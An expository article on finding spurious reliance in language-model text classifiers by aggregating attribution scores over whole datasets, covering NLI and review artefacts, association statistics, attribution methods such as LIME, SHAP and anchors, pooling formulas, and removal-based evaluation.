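# Finding spurious reliance in language models by aggregating attribution scores over whole datasets

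## Spurious reliance, attribution scores and the reason to look at whole datasets

Aggregated attribution is a way to find out which words a language model depends on. An attribution method gives each part of an input an attribution score (many papers call it salience), which measures how much that part contributed to one output of the model. Aggregation collects these scores over hundreds or thousands of texts and summarises them, for instance as a mean per word or as clusters of texts with similar scores. Developers search the summary for cues that the model uses but should not. Most of the research has studied text classifiers of the BERT generation, which have at most a few hundred million parameters and were first trained on general text, then fine-tuned on labelled examples of one task. Today's large generative models differ in size and training, so the results may not apply to them.

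For example, a classifier of film reviews can rely on the numerical ratings written in them. Ross, Marasovic and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, to label IMDB reviews as positive or negative. It labelled 95.9% of test reviews correctly. One review praises the acting and the depth of the characters and ends with "7/10". When a program that searches for small edits changed the rating to "4/10" and left the praise alone, the prediction flipped to negative. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, likewise found that in some reviews that a BERT classifier labelled negative, the highest attribution scores fell on "3", "/" and "10". Test accuracy doesn't reveal this reliance, because the test reviews contain ratings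 too.

### Correlation, use and judgement

Several claims about such a classifier are easily confused. Anyone can show that ratings correlate with labels by counting the reviews. Showing that the classifier uses the ratings requires evidence from the classifier itself. The claim that it should not use them is a judgement about the task. A pattern in the data that correlates with the label but does not belong to the task is an artefact. An artefact that a trained model uses to make predictions is a shortcut, and the model's dependence on it is spurious reliance. Attribution scores are evidence about what the model uses, but readers still have to judge whether it should use it.

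That judgement is hard because it depends on how the classifier will be used. A rating is good evidence of what the reviewer thought, so relying on it matters little if the classifier will only sort IMDB reviews, but matters a lot if it will also be run on reviews without ratings. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers judge whether a correlation is spurious and found that very few use the statistician's definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a human would not use it, or because it does social harm. All of these objections apply to one of Bell and Wang's examples, a pneumonia detector that had learned to spot a metal token which technicians place on the patient. The film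 rating is relevant and a human would use it, so the objection has to be that relying on it fails on other data.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define two probabilities that help separate these cases. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature, in a text that has both the feature and the label, would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text that has neither would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has low sufficiency but often high necessity, because removing it changes the correct label. Even an ideal reader relies on "not", but a model that relies on it while neglecting the words around it is at fault. A high attribution score on "Spielberg" is therefore already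 grounds for suspicion, while a high score on "not" could come from a good model or a bad one.

### Natural language inference and its artefacts

Much of the evidence on "not" comes from natural language inference. In this task, the model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). The best-known dataset, SNLI, has about 550,000 training pairs. To create them, crowd workers read an image caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

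Workers under time pressure fall into habits, such as using negation because it is the easiest way to contradict a sentence. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) give the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, for which the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction. To measure how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on it. The classifier got 67% of SNLI right, against 34% for always guessing the most common label, and about 53% of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources. SNLI still has this problem. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and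 Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a small BERT-like model, and got 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. Much of negation's predictive power comes from how the data was produced. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) note that negation is not associated with contradiction in text produced under more natural conditions.

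The other well-known artefact is word overlap. A quick way to write an entailed sentence is to delete words from the premise, and Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support the rule "if every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, answer entailment" and only 261 that contradict it. The rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". McCoy and colleagues built their test set, HANS, from pairs like the second, where the rule fails.

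### Statistics that need no model

Two common measures of association between a word and a label use only the texts and labels. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often word $w$ and label $y$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}=\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Zero means that the word carries no information about the label. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label in texts with the word and in texts without it:

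$$\mathrm{OR}(w,y)=\frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

Here $a$ is the number of texts that contain the word and have label $y$, and $b$ is the number that contain the word but do not have label $y$. The counts $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding numbers for texts without the word. A ratio of one means there is no association between the word and the label.

The word "nobody" is a good example. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted 2,368 SNLI training pairs that contain it and are labeled contradiction, and 13 that contain it and have another label. So $p(y\mid w)$ is 0.995, while about a third of all pairs are contradictions. The PMI, using base-2 logarithms, is 1.58, just below the maximum of $\log_2 3\approx 1.585$. If the labels are equally common among the 549,367 pairs, the odds of contradiction are about 182 to 1 with "nobody" and about 0.49 to 1 without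 it, an odds ratio of roughly 370.

Both measures go wrong on rare words. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, reaches the ceiling of PMI and so outranks "nobody", and its odds ratio is infinite. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by smoothing, which here meant adding 100 to the raw counts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, prefer a test statistic that takes the number of occurrences $n$ into account:

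$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of the label among texts with the word and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word were uninformative, one third for SNLI. On the counts above, "nobody" gets a $z$ of about 68 and the word that occurs once gets 1.4. Other corrections give other rankings. Román Jaimes ranked word pairs by local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by frequency, and the top sign of contradiction was "in the", although only 42% of its occurrences have that label. With the logarithm of the frequency in its place, "nobody is" came first.

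Even with such corrections, these measures give no information about a model. The digit "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, as Ebert and colleagues point out, so its PMI is unremarkable. Yet it was among the tokens with the highest scores for their classifier.

### The dispute over single-word correlations

Counting may turn up thousands of words associated with a label, and Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, that all of them matter. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label, so that $p(y\mid x_i)$ is uniform for every feature $x_i$, and they hold that language understanding is such a task. In their example, "amazing" is associated with positive film reviews, but a competent speaker knows that it can be negated or sarcastic and would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, the correlation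 reflects how often reviewers write "amazing", and a dataset meant to test understanding should not contain that correlation.

They also model how such correlations arise. Suppose someone building a dataset with two labels draws examples from an unbiased source, but discards an example with probability $r$ whenever a certain word occurs with the "wrong" label. Among the remaining texts with that word, the share with the other label is $1/(2-r)$. With $r=0.5$, that share is two thirds, however much data the person collects. A larger dataset makes the bias easier to detect and easier for a model to learn.

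In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that this criterion groups together very different correlations. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the label the same, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" flips it. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that being uninformative alone and being irrelevant to the label are separate properties, and neither implies the other. "Pizza" can be informative though it has no effect on the sentiment. And if writers used negation in exactly half of all positive sentences and half of all negative ones, "delicious" would be as common in complaints as in praise and so uninformative by itself, although replacing it would still reverse the meaning. Outside that perfectly balanced case, some word will always correlate with the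 label, so deciding which correlations threaten a model's robustness requires knowledge of the task.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) raise a different objection in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Suppose the training texts are "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, but a model can still memorise the pairs, and will then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs as well moves the problem to triples, and balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. Uniformity seems best treated as a screen that produces a long list of candidates, including both genuine sentiment words like "terrible" and spurious cues like "Spielberg".

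### When a correlation becomes reliance

Ebert and colleagues also cite Eisenstein for the claim that models do not pick up every correlation in their training data. Eisenstein writes about labels and causal structure and does not test any models, so support for the claim has to come from experiments.

Gururangan and colleagues argued that models rely heavily on artefacts in the hypothesis, after splitting the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier labelled a pair correctly. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the pairs that the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. But the second group may simply be harder. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested reliance more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model labelled correctly, kept the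 hypothesis, and rewrote the premise by hand so that a different label became right. A model that ignored the premise would keep predicting the old label and always be wrong. RoBERTa-base scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six possible label changes and 42% on the sixth, from neutral to entailment, with 50 pairs for each. So the model mostly used the premise, in spite of the artefacts. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the experiment to more tasks and datasets and found more mixed results, with some models relying on the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

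Serrano and colleagues found reliance in a different way. They took test pairs containing a word strongly associated with a label, and compared a model's accuracy when the pair had the usual label for that word with its accuracy when the label was unusual. RoBERTa-large on SNLI was more accurate on the pairs with usual labels, by a margin that chance would almost never produce (p-values below $10^{-22}$). They then reweighted the training data to even out the labels for 3,866 words at once, and trained new models. The bias weakened but remained clear, perhaps because the reweighting had made the imbalance of two-word phrases worse. This is compatible with Srikanth and Rudinger's findings, since a model can use the premise most of the time and still lean towards contradiction when "nobody" appears. A table of word counts would have looked cleaner after the reweighting even though most of the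 model's bias remained, so finding out what a model relies on requires examining the model itself.

### How attribution methods work

Attribution methods do this one prediction at a time. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for one class on text $x$, and let $e_i$ be the vector that represents the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word).

The gradient norm measures how fast the output changes as one nudges a token's vector:

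$$s_i=\lVert\nabla_{e_i}f(x)\rVert_2$$

This score is never negative, so it gives the strength of a token's influence but not its direction. A variant called gradient × input instead takes the dot product of the gradient with $e_i$, which gives a signed score. The sign shows whether the token pushes towards the class or away from it.

Integrated gradients address a weakness of plain gradients, which describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the input and can be near zero where the model is already confident. The method moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a text of padding tokens with vectors $e'_i$, to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

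$$s_i=(e_i-e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{e_i}f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The signed scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, so they divide up the whole change in output. They also depend on the choice of baseline.

Models like BERT compute attention weights as they process text, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from all positions, with weights that are positive and sum to one. A large weight on a token means that much of the average came from that token's position, but it doesn't show how later layers used the information. There are also many layers, each with several sets of weights, so the analyst has to choose which to read or how to combine them.

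LIME treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed or masked, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its signed score.

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. A word's score is its average contribution when it joins a subset $S$ of the $n$ words in the text:

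$$s_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The number of subsets doubles with every added word, so for anything longer than a short sentence practical versions estimate the sum.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) stresses that these procedures measure different things and give different results. A Google Research article of the same title (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) shows a sentence for a sentiment classifier in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient × input, and a middling one from integrated gradients and LIME. Settings also matter, since changing the token that LIME uses to mask words sometimes changed its scores noticeably. A score is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model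 depends on. A neat display of coloured words is not evidence that the scores are faithful.

### Why one text is not enough

Suppose, though, that the scores are faithful, and that "not" gets by far the highest score when a classifier labels the hypothesis about the bamboo sticks a contradiction. The classifier may have learned to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. Or it may have compared the two sentences and found that "not" makes them conflict, which is correct, because the hypothesis wouldn't contradict the premise without that word. In both cases the prediction depends heavily on "not", so a faithful method should give the word a high score.

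Their behaviour on other pairs separates them, above all on pairs where "not" occurs and the answer is entailment or neutral. If "not" dominates the scores there too, whatever the premise, and the prediction is still contradiction, then the model is systematically ignoring context. Ebert and colleagues ask whether a model does this with "not", and observe that answering by hand would mean reading score maps for a large number of inputs. A developer who reads only a few may generalise from unrepresentative ones. The developer may also miss a real cue, because one that no human would think of using can look like noise in a single text and become recognisable only when it recurs in hundreds of others.

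## How scores for single words become a ranking for the whole corpus

To find cues that recur across hundreds of texts, a developer needs one score per word, so that the words can be ranked by influence. This takes six steps: choosing which model output to explain, scoring the tokens, merging pieces of words, putting different texts on a common scale, pooling each word's scores, and sorting the words. The choices made at each step can change the ranking, and the pooling formula can change it completely.

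### From tokens to words

Most studies explain the score of the predicted class, which is the class the model ranks highest. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares this with explaining the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. Only the loss requires labelled texts. But the predicted class varies between texts, so the score for "great" may measure the word's effect on the positive class in one review and on the negative class in another. Developers therefore usually pool the scores for each predicted class separately.

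Gradient methods score each of the hundreds of numbers in a token's vector. Some developers combine these scores into one per token by taking the norm, as in the gradient norm above. Others take the mean, which keeps the sign but lets positive and negative scores cancel.

BERT and similar models also split less common words into pieces. *More Than Words* (2021) gives the example of "ailments", which becomes "ai", "lm" and "ents", and averages the scores of the pieces. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds them up, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest. If the pieces score 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, averaging gives the word 0.3, adding gives 0.9 and taking the highest gives 0.6. Adding preserves SHAP's useful property that the scores sum to the change in the model's output, but words with many pieces can accumulate high scores. Averaging dilutes the score of a single piece that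 mattered. Common words usually stay whole, so the choice of rule affects how names and rare words compare with them.

If the attribution method removes or masks parts of the input, the developer can avoid merging scores by removing or masking whole words. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that this gave much more reliable scores than scoring small slices of audio and merging them afterwards. That result is for speech models, and the gain may differ for text.

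Another problem is that words in short texts tend to get larger scores, because LIME and SHAP divide a prediction among the words of a text. If the scores add up to a probability of 0.9, the average word gets 0.09 in a text of ten words and 0.0045 in a text of 200. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) point out in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* that raw scores from different texts may therefore not be comparable. To correct for this, Ebert and colleagues scale each text's scores to a vector of unit length. But in a text where no word matters much, scaling magnifies small, noisy scores until they count as much as those from a text with one decisive word.

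Common tools such as the SHAP software package pool scores by averaging their magnitudes over all examples. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) found that all ten developers they interviewed used rankings made this way. The method suits tables, where every record has a value for every feature, but most words are absent from most texts. If an absent word counts as zero, dividing by the number of texts gives the same ranking as adding up the magnitudes, because the divisor is the same for every word. Dividing instead by the number of times each word occurs gives a very different ranking.

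### Anchors

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) compared several pooling formulas using an attribution method that gives each token a yes or a no. The method comes from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). An anchor is a set of words that, if kept in place, almost always keeps the prediction the same, however the rest of the text changes. In one of their examples, "not" and "bad" together anchor a positive prediction for "This movie is not bad."

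Mor and colleagues consider only anchors of one word. Let $f(d)$ be the class that the model predicts for document $d$. The word $w$ at position $i$ is an anchor of $d$ if

$$\Pr_{x\sim\Delta_d}\bigl[f(x)=f(d)\mid (w,i)\in x\bigr]\ge\tau$$

Here $x$ is a random variant of the document that still has $w$ at position $i$. The program makes these variants by masking other words and filling the gaps with plausible replacements from DistilBERT, a small language model. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.95.

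An anchor is sufficient for the prediction but may not be necessary. In a review that contains both "wonderful" and "perfect", each may be an anchor, yet deleting either one may not change the prediction. Irrelevant words can also qualify as anchors. If a review is so clearly positive that nearly all its variants remain positive, every word in it qualifies, even "the". The program makes further mistakes because it estimates the probability from a limited number of variants.

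The method may also be biased before any scores are pooled. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed a version of Anchors that searches all sets of words and replaces the removed words with a placeholder. They proved that, for linear classifiers whose inputs give extra weight to words found in few documents, this version picks words by their coefficient multiplied by this rarity weight. Experiments with neural networks gave a similar pattern. They also proved that, for simple if-then classifiers, the method can leave out a decisive word if the text repeats it often enough, because some copies are likely to survive the random replacement. Mor and colleagues use single words and more natural replacements, so these results may not carry over exactly.

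### Sums and averages

Let $A^+(w,c)$ be the number of times that $w$ is an anchor in documents that the model assigns to class $c$, and let $A^-(w,c)$ be the number of times that it occurs in those documents without being an anchor. The simplest score is

$$G_{\text{sum}}(w,c)=\sqrt{A^+(w,c)}$$

The square root does not change the order of the words. The formula comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME and summed the magnitudes of LIME's scores instead of counts. The paper used the formula to choose a few explanations for a person to read that together cover as many important words as possible. Such a sum works well for a shortcut that appears in many texts. In that paper, a classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity using the word "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training texts.

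Van der Linden and colleagues object that the formula assumes that words matter more if they occur more often. A word like "the" may get a tiny, noisy score each time, but thousands of tiny scores make a large total. They propose the average score per occurrence, which for anchors is

$$G_{\text{avg}}(w,c)=\frac{A^+(w,c)}{A^+(w,c)+A^-(w,c)}$$

Averaging removes the advantage of frequent words but favors rare ones. A word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets the highest possible score of 1, while a word that is an anchor in 90 of its 100 occurrences gets 0.9. Because there is so little data on each rare word, some will rank near the top by chance. PMI has the same weakness. Averaging also assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. If a word is decisive for one class but has no effect in texts about other things, averaging over all texts hides its influence, which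 is another reason to pool by class.

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, combine an average with another kind of normalisation. They multiply the magnitude of each LIME score by its share of the total in that explanation, then average over the set $E(w)$ of explanations that use the word:

$$S(w)=\frac{1}{|E(w)|}\sum_{j\in E(w)}\frac{|s_{j,w}|}{\sum_k |s_{j,k}|}\,|s_{j,w}|$$

A score of 0.3 contributes 0.18 if all the scores in its text add up to 0.5, but only 0.03 if they add up to 3, so words that dominate an explanation count for more. Ahern and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits by having 83 participants choose the picture that best highlighted the distinctive parts of a digit. NormLIME got 939 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient methods 151 and 132. The votes show that people found NormLIME's pictures more sensible, but not that the pictures were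 faithful. However, a separate test based on retraining also favoured NormLIME. On text, dividing by the number of explanations would still leave rare words with an advantage.

Van der Linden and colleagues also propose a score that penalises words whose influence is spread over several classes. For each word, divide $G_{\text{sum}}(w,c)$ by its total over all classes to get shares $h(w,c)$, and compute their entropy, which is zero if one class has everything and highest if the shares are equal:

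$$H_w=-\sum_c h(w,c)\log h(w,c)$$

The score is then

$$G_{\text{ent}}(w,c)=\left(1-\frac{H_w-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)G_{\text{sum}}(w,c)$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. With anchors, the penalty often has little to act on, because Mor and colleagues found that most words are anchors for at most one class. The ranking then stays close to that of the plain sum.

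When a word is an anchor in two classes, the penalty can be severe. Suppose there are only two classes, the entropies of the words range from 0 to 1 bit, and a word is an anchor 40 times in one class and 10 times in the other. Taking square roots reduces the ratio from four to one to two to one, so the entropy is 0.92 and the word keeps only 8% of its score, which falls from 6.3 to about 0.5. A word that was an anchor only once scores 1 and ranks higher.

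### The probabilistic score

Mor and colleagues try to correct for both frequency and noise with a simple model of how anchors arise. They assume that the words of each class come from two distributions, $q$ for words that influence the prediction and $p$ for background words. Tokens not marked as anchors come from $p$. A token marked as an anchor comes from $q$ with probability $\alpha$; otherwise, the mark is a mistake and the token comes from $p$. They choose the $p$ and $q$ that make the observed documents most likely, and rank words by $q$.

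The solution needs only two shares. Let $a(w)$ be the word's share of all anchor tokens in the class, and $b(w)$ its share of all non-anchor tokens:

$$a(w)=\frac{A^+(w,c)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w',c)},\qquad b(w)=\frac{A^-(w,c)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w',c)}$$

Background words make up all the non-anchors, so $b(w)$ is the estimate of $p(w)$. Anchors are a mixture, so $a(w)$ should equal $\alpha q(w)+(1-\alpha)p(w)$. Solving for $q$ gives

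$$\tilde q(w)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,a(w)-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)b(w)$$

The result can be negative for a word that is rarely an anchor. Mor and colleagues smooth the values to make them all positive without changing their order.

An invented example shows how the formulas differ. Suppose a class contains 1,000 anchor tokens and 99,000 non-anchor tokens, and $\alpha=0.5$, the value Mor and colleagues used. The score is then $2a(w)-b(w)$, which for "christmas" is $2\times0.04-0.0006=0.0794$.

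| Word | Anchor tokens | Non-anchor tokens | Square root of sum | Average | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 60 | 5,940 | **7.75** | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| "christmas" | 40 | 60 | 6.32 | 0.40 | **0.0794** |
| a word seen once | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0.002 |

The sum ranks "the" first, although only 1% of its occurrences are anchors, the same rate as for all tokens in the class. The average gives the top rank to the word that appears only once. The probabilistic score ranks "christmas" first because the word is common among anchors and rare elsewhere.

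Yet "the" still comes second, well above the word seen once. Rewriting the formula shows why:

$$\tilde q(w)=b(w)+\frac{a(w)-b(w)}{\alpha}$$

If a word is equally common among anchors and non-anchors, the second term is zero and the score equals the word's frequency, whatever the value of $\alpha$. So "the" keeps its score of 0.06. If "christmas" were an anchor in 30 of its 100 occurrences instead of 40, with the totals unchanged, it would score 0.0593 and fall just below "the". The method therefore reduces the bias towards frequent words but does not remove it. A smaller $\alpha$ assumes that more of the anchors are mistakes and gives more weight to the difference between the two shares. At $\alpha=0.2$, "christmas" with 30 anchors would score 0.147. At $\alpha=1$, the score is just $a(w)$, and the ranking is the same as for the sum.

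### Judging a ranking by removing words

To decide which ranking is better, researchers remove the top words and see how far the model's output falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced the usual measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), for images. They replaced small patches with random pixels, beginning with the patch that had the highest attribution score. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals and $L$ is the total number of removals,

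$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over all inputs. The order matters because early drops count in every later term. Suppose a review has a probability of 0.9 of being positive, and this stays at 0.9 without "the", falls to 0.5 without "great" as well, and falls to 0.3 without "love" too. Removing them in that order gives $(0+0.4+0.6)/4=0.25$. If "great" goes first, then "love", then "the", with the same effects, the result is $(0.4+0.6+0.6)/4=0.4$. The measure is still in use. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, computes it for removal in descending, ascending and random order.

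Van der Linden and colleagues adapted the measure to rankings of a whole corpus. From each text, they removed whichever of its words ranked highest in the corpus. They tested an LSTM (an older type of neural network) on 3,000 short reviews and a convolutional network on newsgroup posts in 20 categories. Ranking words by their summed LIME scores did only slightly better than removing words at random. The average and the entropy-weighted score both did clearly better, with the average slightly ahead on the reviews and the entropy-weighted score ahead on the newsgroup posts.

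Mor and colleagues found almost the opposite, with the average coming last among the pooling formulas. They used two sets of tweets with sentiment labels, one about the coronavirus and one about the film *The Social Dilemma*, and two sets of Amazon reviews labelled spam or not spam, one of toys and one of kitchen goods. All texts had at most 200 characters, and each test set held between 3,000 and 12,500 texts. The classifiers were logistic regression, BERT and DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT), all much smaller than today's generative models. For each class, they removed only the 20 highest-ranked words. The probabilistic score consistently produced the steepest early drop, but the plain sum and the entropy-weighted score did about as well overall.

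The difference in removal rules probably explains much of this conflict. When every text loses its own highest-ranked words, the summed ranking removes words like "the" and "and" first, which has little effect, while the averaged ranking removes distinctive words. When only 20 words can be removed from the entire corpus, a list of rare words leaves almost every text unchanged, so the average drop is close to zero even if each word is decisive where it occurs. The rule used by Mor and colleagues therefore favors common words. That suits a developer who wants a short list that accounts for many predictions, but it would undervalue a strong shortcut that affects one text in a thousand.

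The measure hardly separates the three best formulas, so Mor and colleagues base their argument for the probabilistic score partly on the word lists. For toy reviews that DeBERTa classed as not spam, the summed list begins "not", "but", "it", "the", "disappointment", "to", "this". The averaged list begins "narrower", "tipping", "expanding", "mouths". The probabilistic list is easier to interpret. It begins "not", "but", "disappointment", "broke", "small", although the next word is "it", as one would expect from a formula that still gives some weight to frequency.

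A high AOPC is not evidence that a model relies on spurious features. For positive tweets about the coronavirus, the probabilistic list begins "hand", "like", "help", "good". "Good" is a genuine feature of positive tweets, while "hand" is on the list mostly because people wrote about hand sanitiser. If removing either word lowers the predicted probability, that raises the ranking's AOPC. Even a perfect classifier that used no shortcuts could produce a list with a high AOPC. Removing words also leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, which may cause part of the drop in probability.

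AOPC values also depend on how a model combines its inputs. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give the example of two linear models with four inputs, all equal to one. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Removing the inputs from largest weight to smallest gives average drops of 0.75 and 0.90, although both attributions are perfect. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each value between the lowest and highest that any order of removal could give for that model and input. Mor and colleagues compare rankings on the same classifier, so their conclusions don't depend on comparisons between models. But a developer can't use raw AOPC values to decide which of two classifiers has the more faithful ranking.

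Mor and colleagues obtained better evidence about shortcuts from an additional experiment, in which they wrote short sentences containing highly ranked words and added them to every text with the opposite label. Adding "The pandemic affected crude oil prices" to the coronavirus tweets lowered accuracy by 57%, compared with 7% for the same sentence without "crude". "I bought hand sanitizers" lowered it by 44%, compared with 2% without "hand". Such bland statements should hardly affect a tweet's sentiment, so a large drop suggests that the classifier relies too heavily on one word. However, because the researchers wrote the sentences by hand, the figures do not show how many of the words on the lists are shortcuts.

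### Computing cost

Explaining a whole corpus can take a long time. A simple gradient score needs only one forward and one backward pass per text, but methods based on random variants need many predictions for each text. The 2016 LIME paper reported that explaining one prediction of a random forest with 5,000 variants took just under three seconds on a laptop. At three seconds each, 10,000 texts take more than eight hours. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants, still lists computing time among the method's main problems, along with explanations that change between runs.

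Anchors is slower still, because it has to test each token separately. When Mor and colleagues ran the public code on 10,000 documents, it took almost two days, or about 17 seconds per document. They improved the code, which cut the running time to a little over an hour. They then added several shortcuts that made the computation up to 30 times faster, usually with little loss of quality.

To save time, the program keeps a provisional list of the top words and updates it after each document, so that a user can stop early. It skips any other word that would not make the list even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors, which saves 30% to 40% of the time. The program also chooses replacements for masked words from 50 candidates instead of 500, which saved time and sometimes improved the ranking. It also accepts less certainty about whether each token is an anchor, since a few mistakes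 matter little in a total over thousands of documents. The faster versions generally shared about 80% of their top 20 words with the original.

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ for words that had often been anchors in earlier documents saved time but reduced quality more than any other change. It also introduces a bias, because words that are often anchors in early documents then have a lower threshold to meet in later ones.

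Finally, Mor and colleagues leave out stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "it", and words that occur fewer than five times. These filters target the words that averages and sums rank too high, and they also save time. But they can remove real findings, such as "not", which comes first on the unfiltered probabilistic list for toy reviews and disappears when stop words are removed. If the stop-word list contained "not", "no" or "nobody", a developer who applied the same filter to a natural language inference model would never see those words in the ranking, however much the model relied on them.

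## What averaging attribution scores hides

Even when "not" stays in the ranking, averaging can push it to the bottom. An average replaces hundreds of scores for a word with one number, and very different sets of scores can have the same average.

### Signs that cancel

Averaging attribution scores can hide a word's effect because positive and negative scores cancel. If each word in a sentiment classifier's input is scored by how far it pushes the output towards the positive class, "not" might score +0.4 in "not bad" and −0.4 in "not good". If the corpus contains both uses equally often, the average is zero, the same as for a word with no effect. Scoring the push towards the predicted class would fix this case, because "not" supports the prediction both times. But scores can still cancel within one class. In reviews that the classifier labels positive, "not" may support the prediction in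 "not bad at all" and oppose it in "not as funny as the first film".

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measured cancellation inside generative models. They took internal components, such as single neurons, replaced a component's output on one prompt with its output on another, and recorded the effect $I$ on the model's prediction. Their cancellation ratio compares the total effect with the total magnitude:

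$$1-\frac{\left|\sum_x I(x)\right|}{\sum_x |I(x)|}$$

The ratio is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. It is 1 for "not" in the example above, and would be 0.5 if three quarters of the uses scored +0.4 and one quarter scored −0.4. Kramár and colleagues chose to average magnitudes because positive and negative effects cancelled often enough on 120 pairs of prompts where the model had to supply the right name. That was one narrow task, and the ratio for words may differ.

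Positive and negative contributions can also cancel within a single score. A Shapley value is an average over subsets of words, and Amoukou and Brunel (2026) point out in *Regional Explanations* that an influential feature can score near zero because its contributions to different subsets offset each other. Averaging the magnitudes of scores over texts doesn't fix this, because the cancellation happens when each score is computed.

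In the extreme case, a feature's score is zero on every input that can occur, even though the function clearly depends on that feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs such a function. SHAP computations mix the features of different inputs, and the function's values on these artificial mixtures are chosen so that everything cancels. The example proves that a zero average doesn't guarantee that a feature is unused, but it doesn't show how often trained models behave like this.

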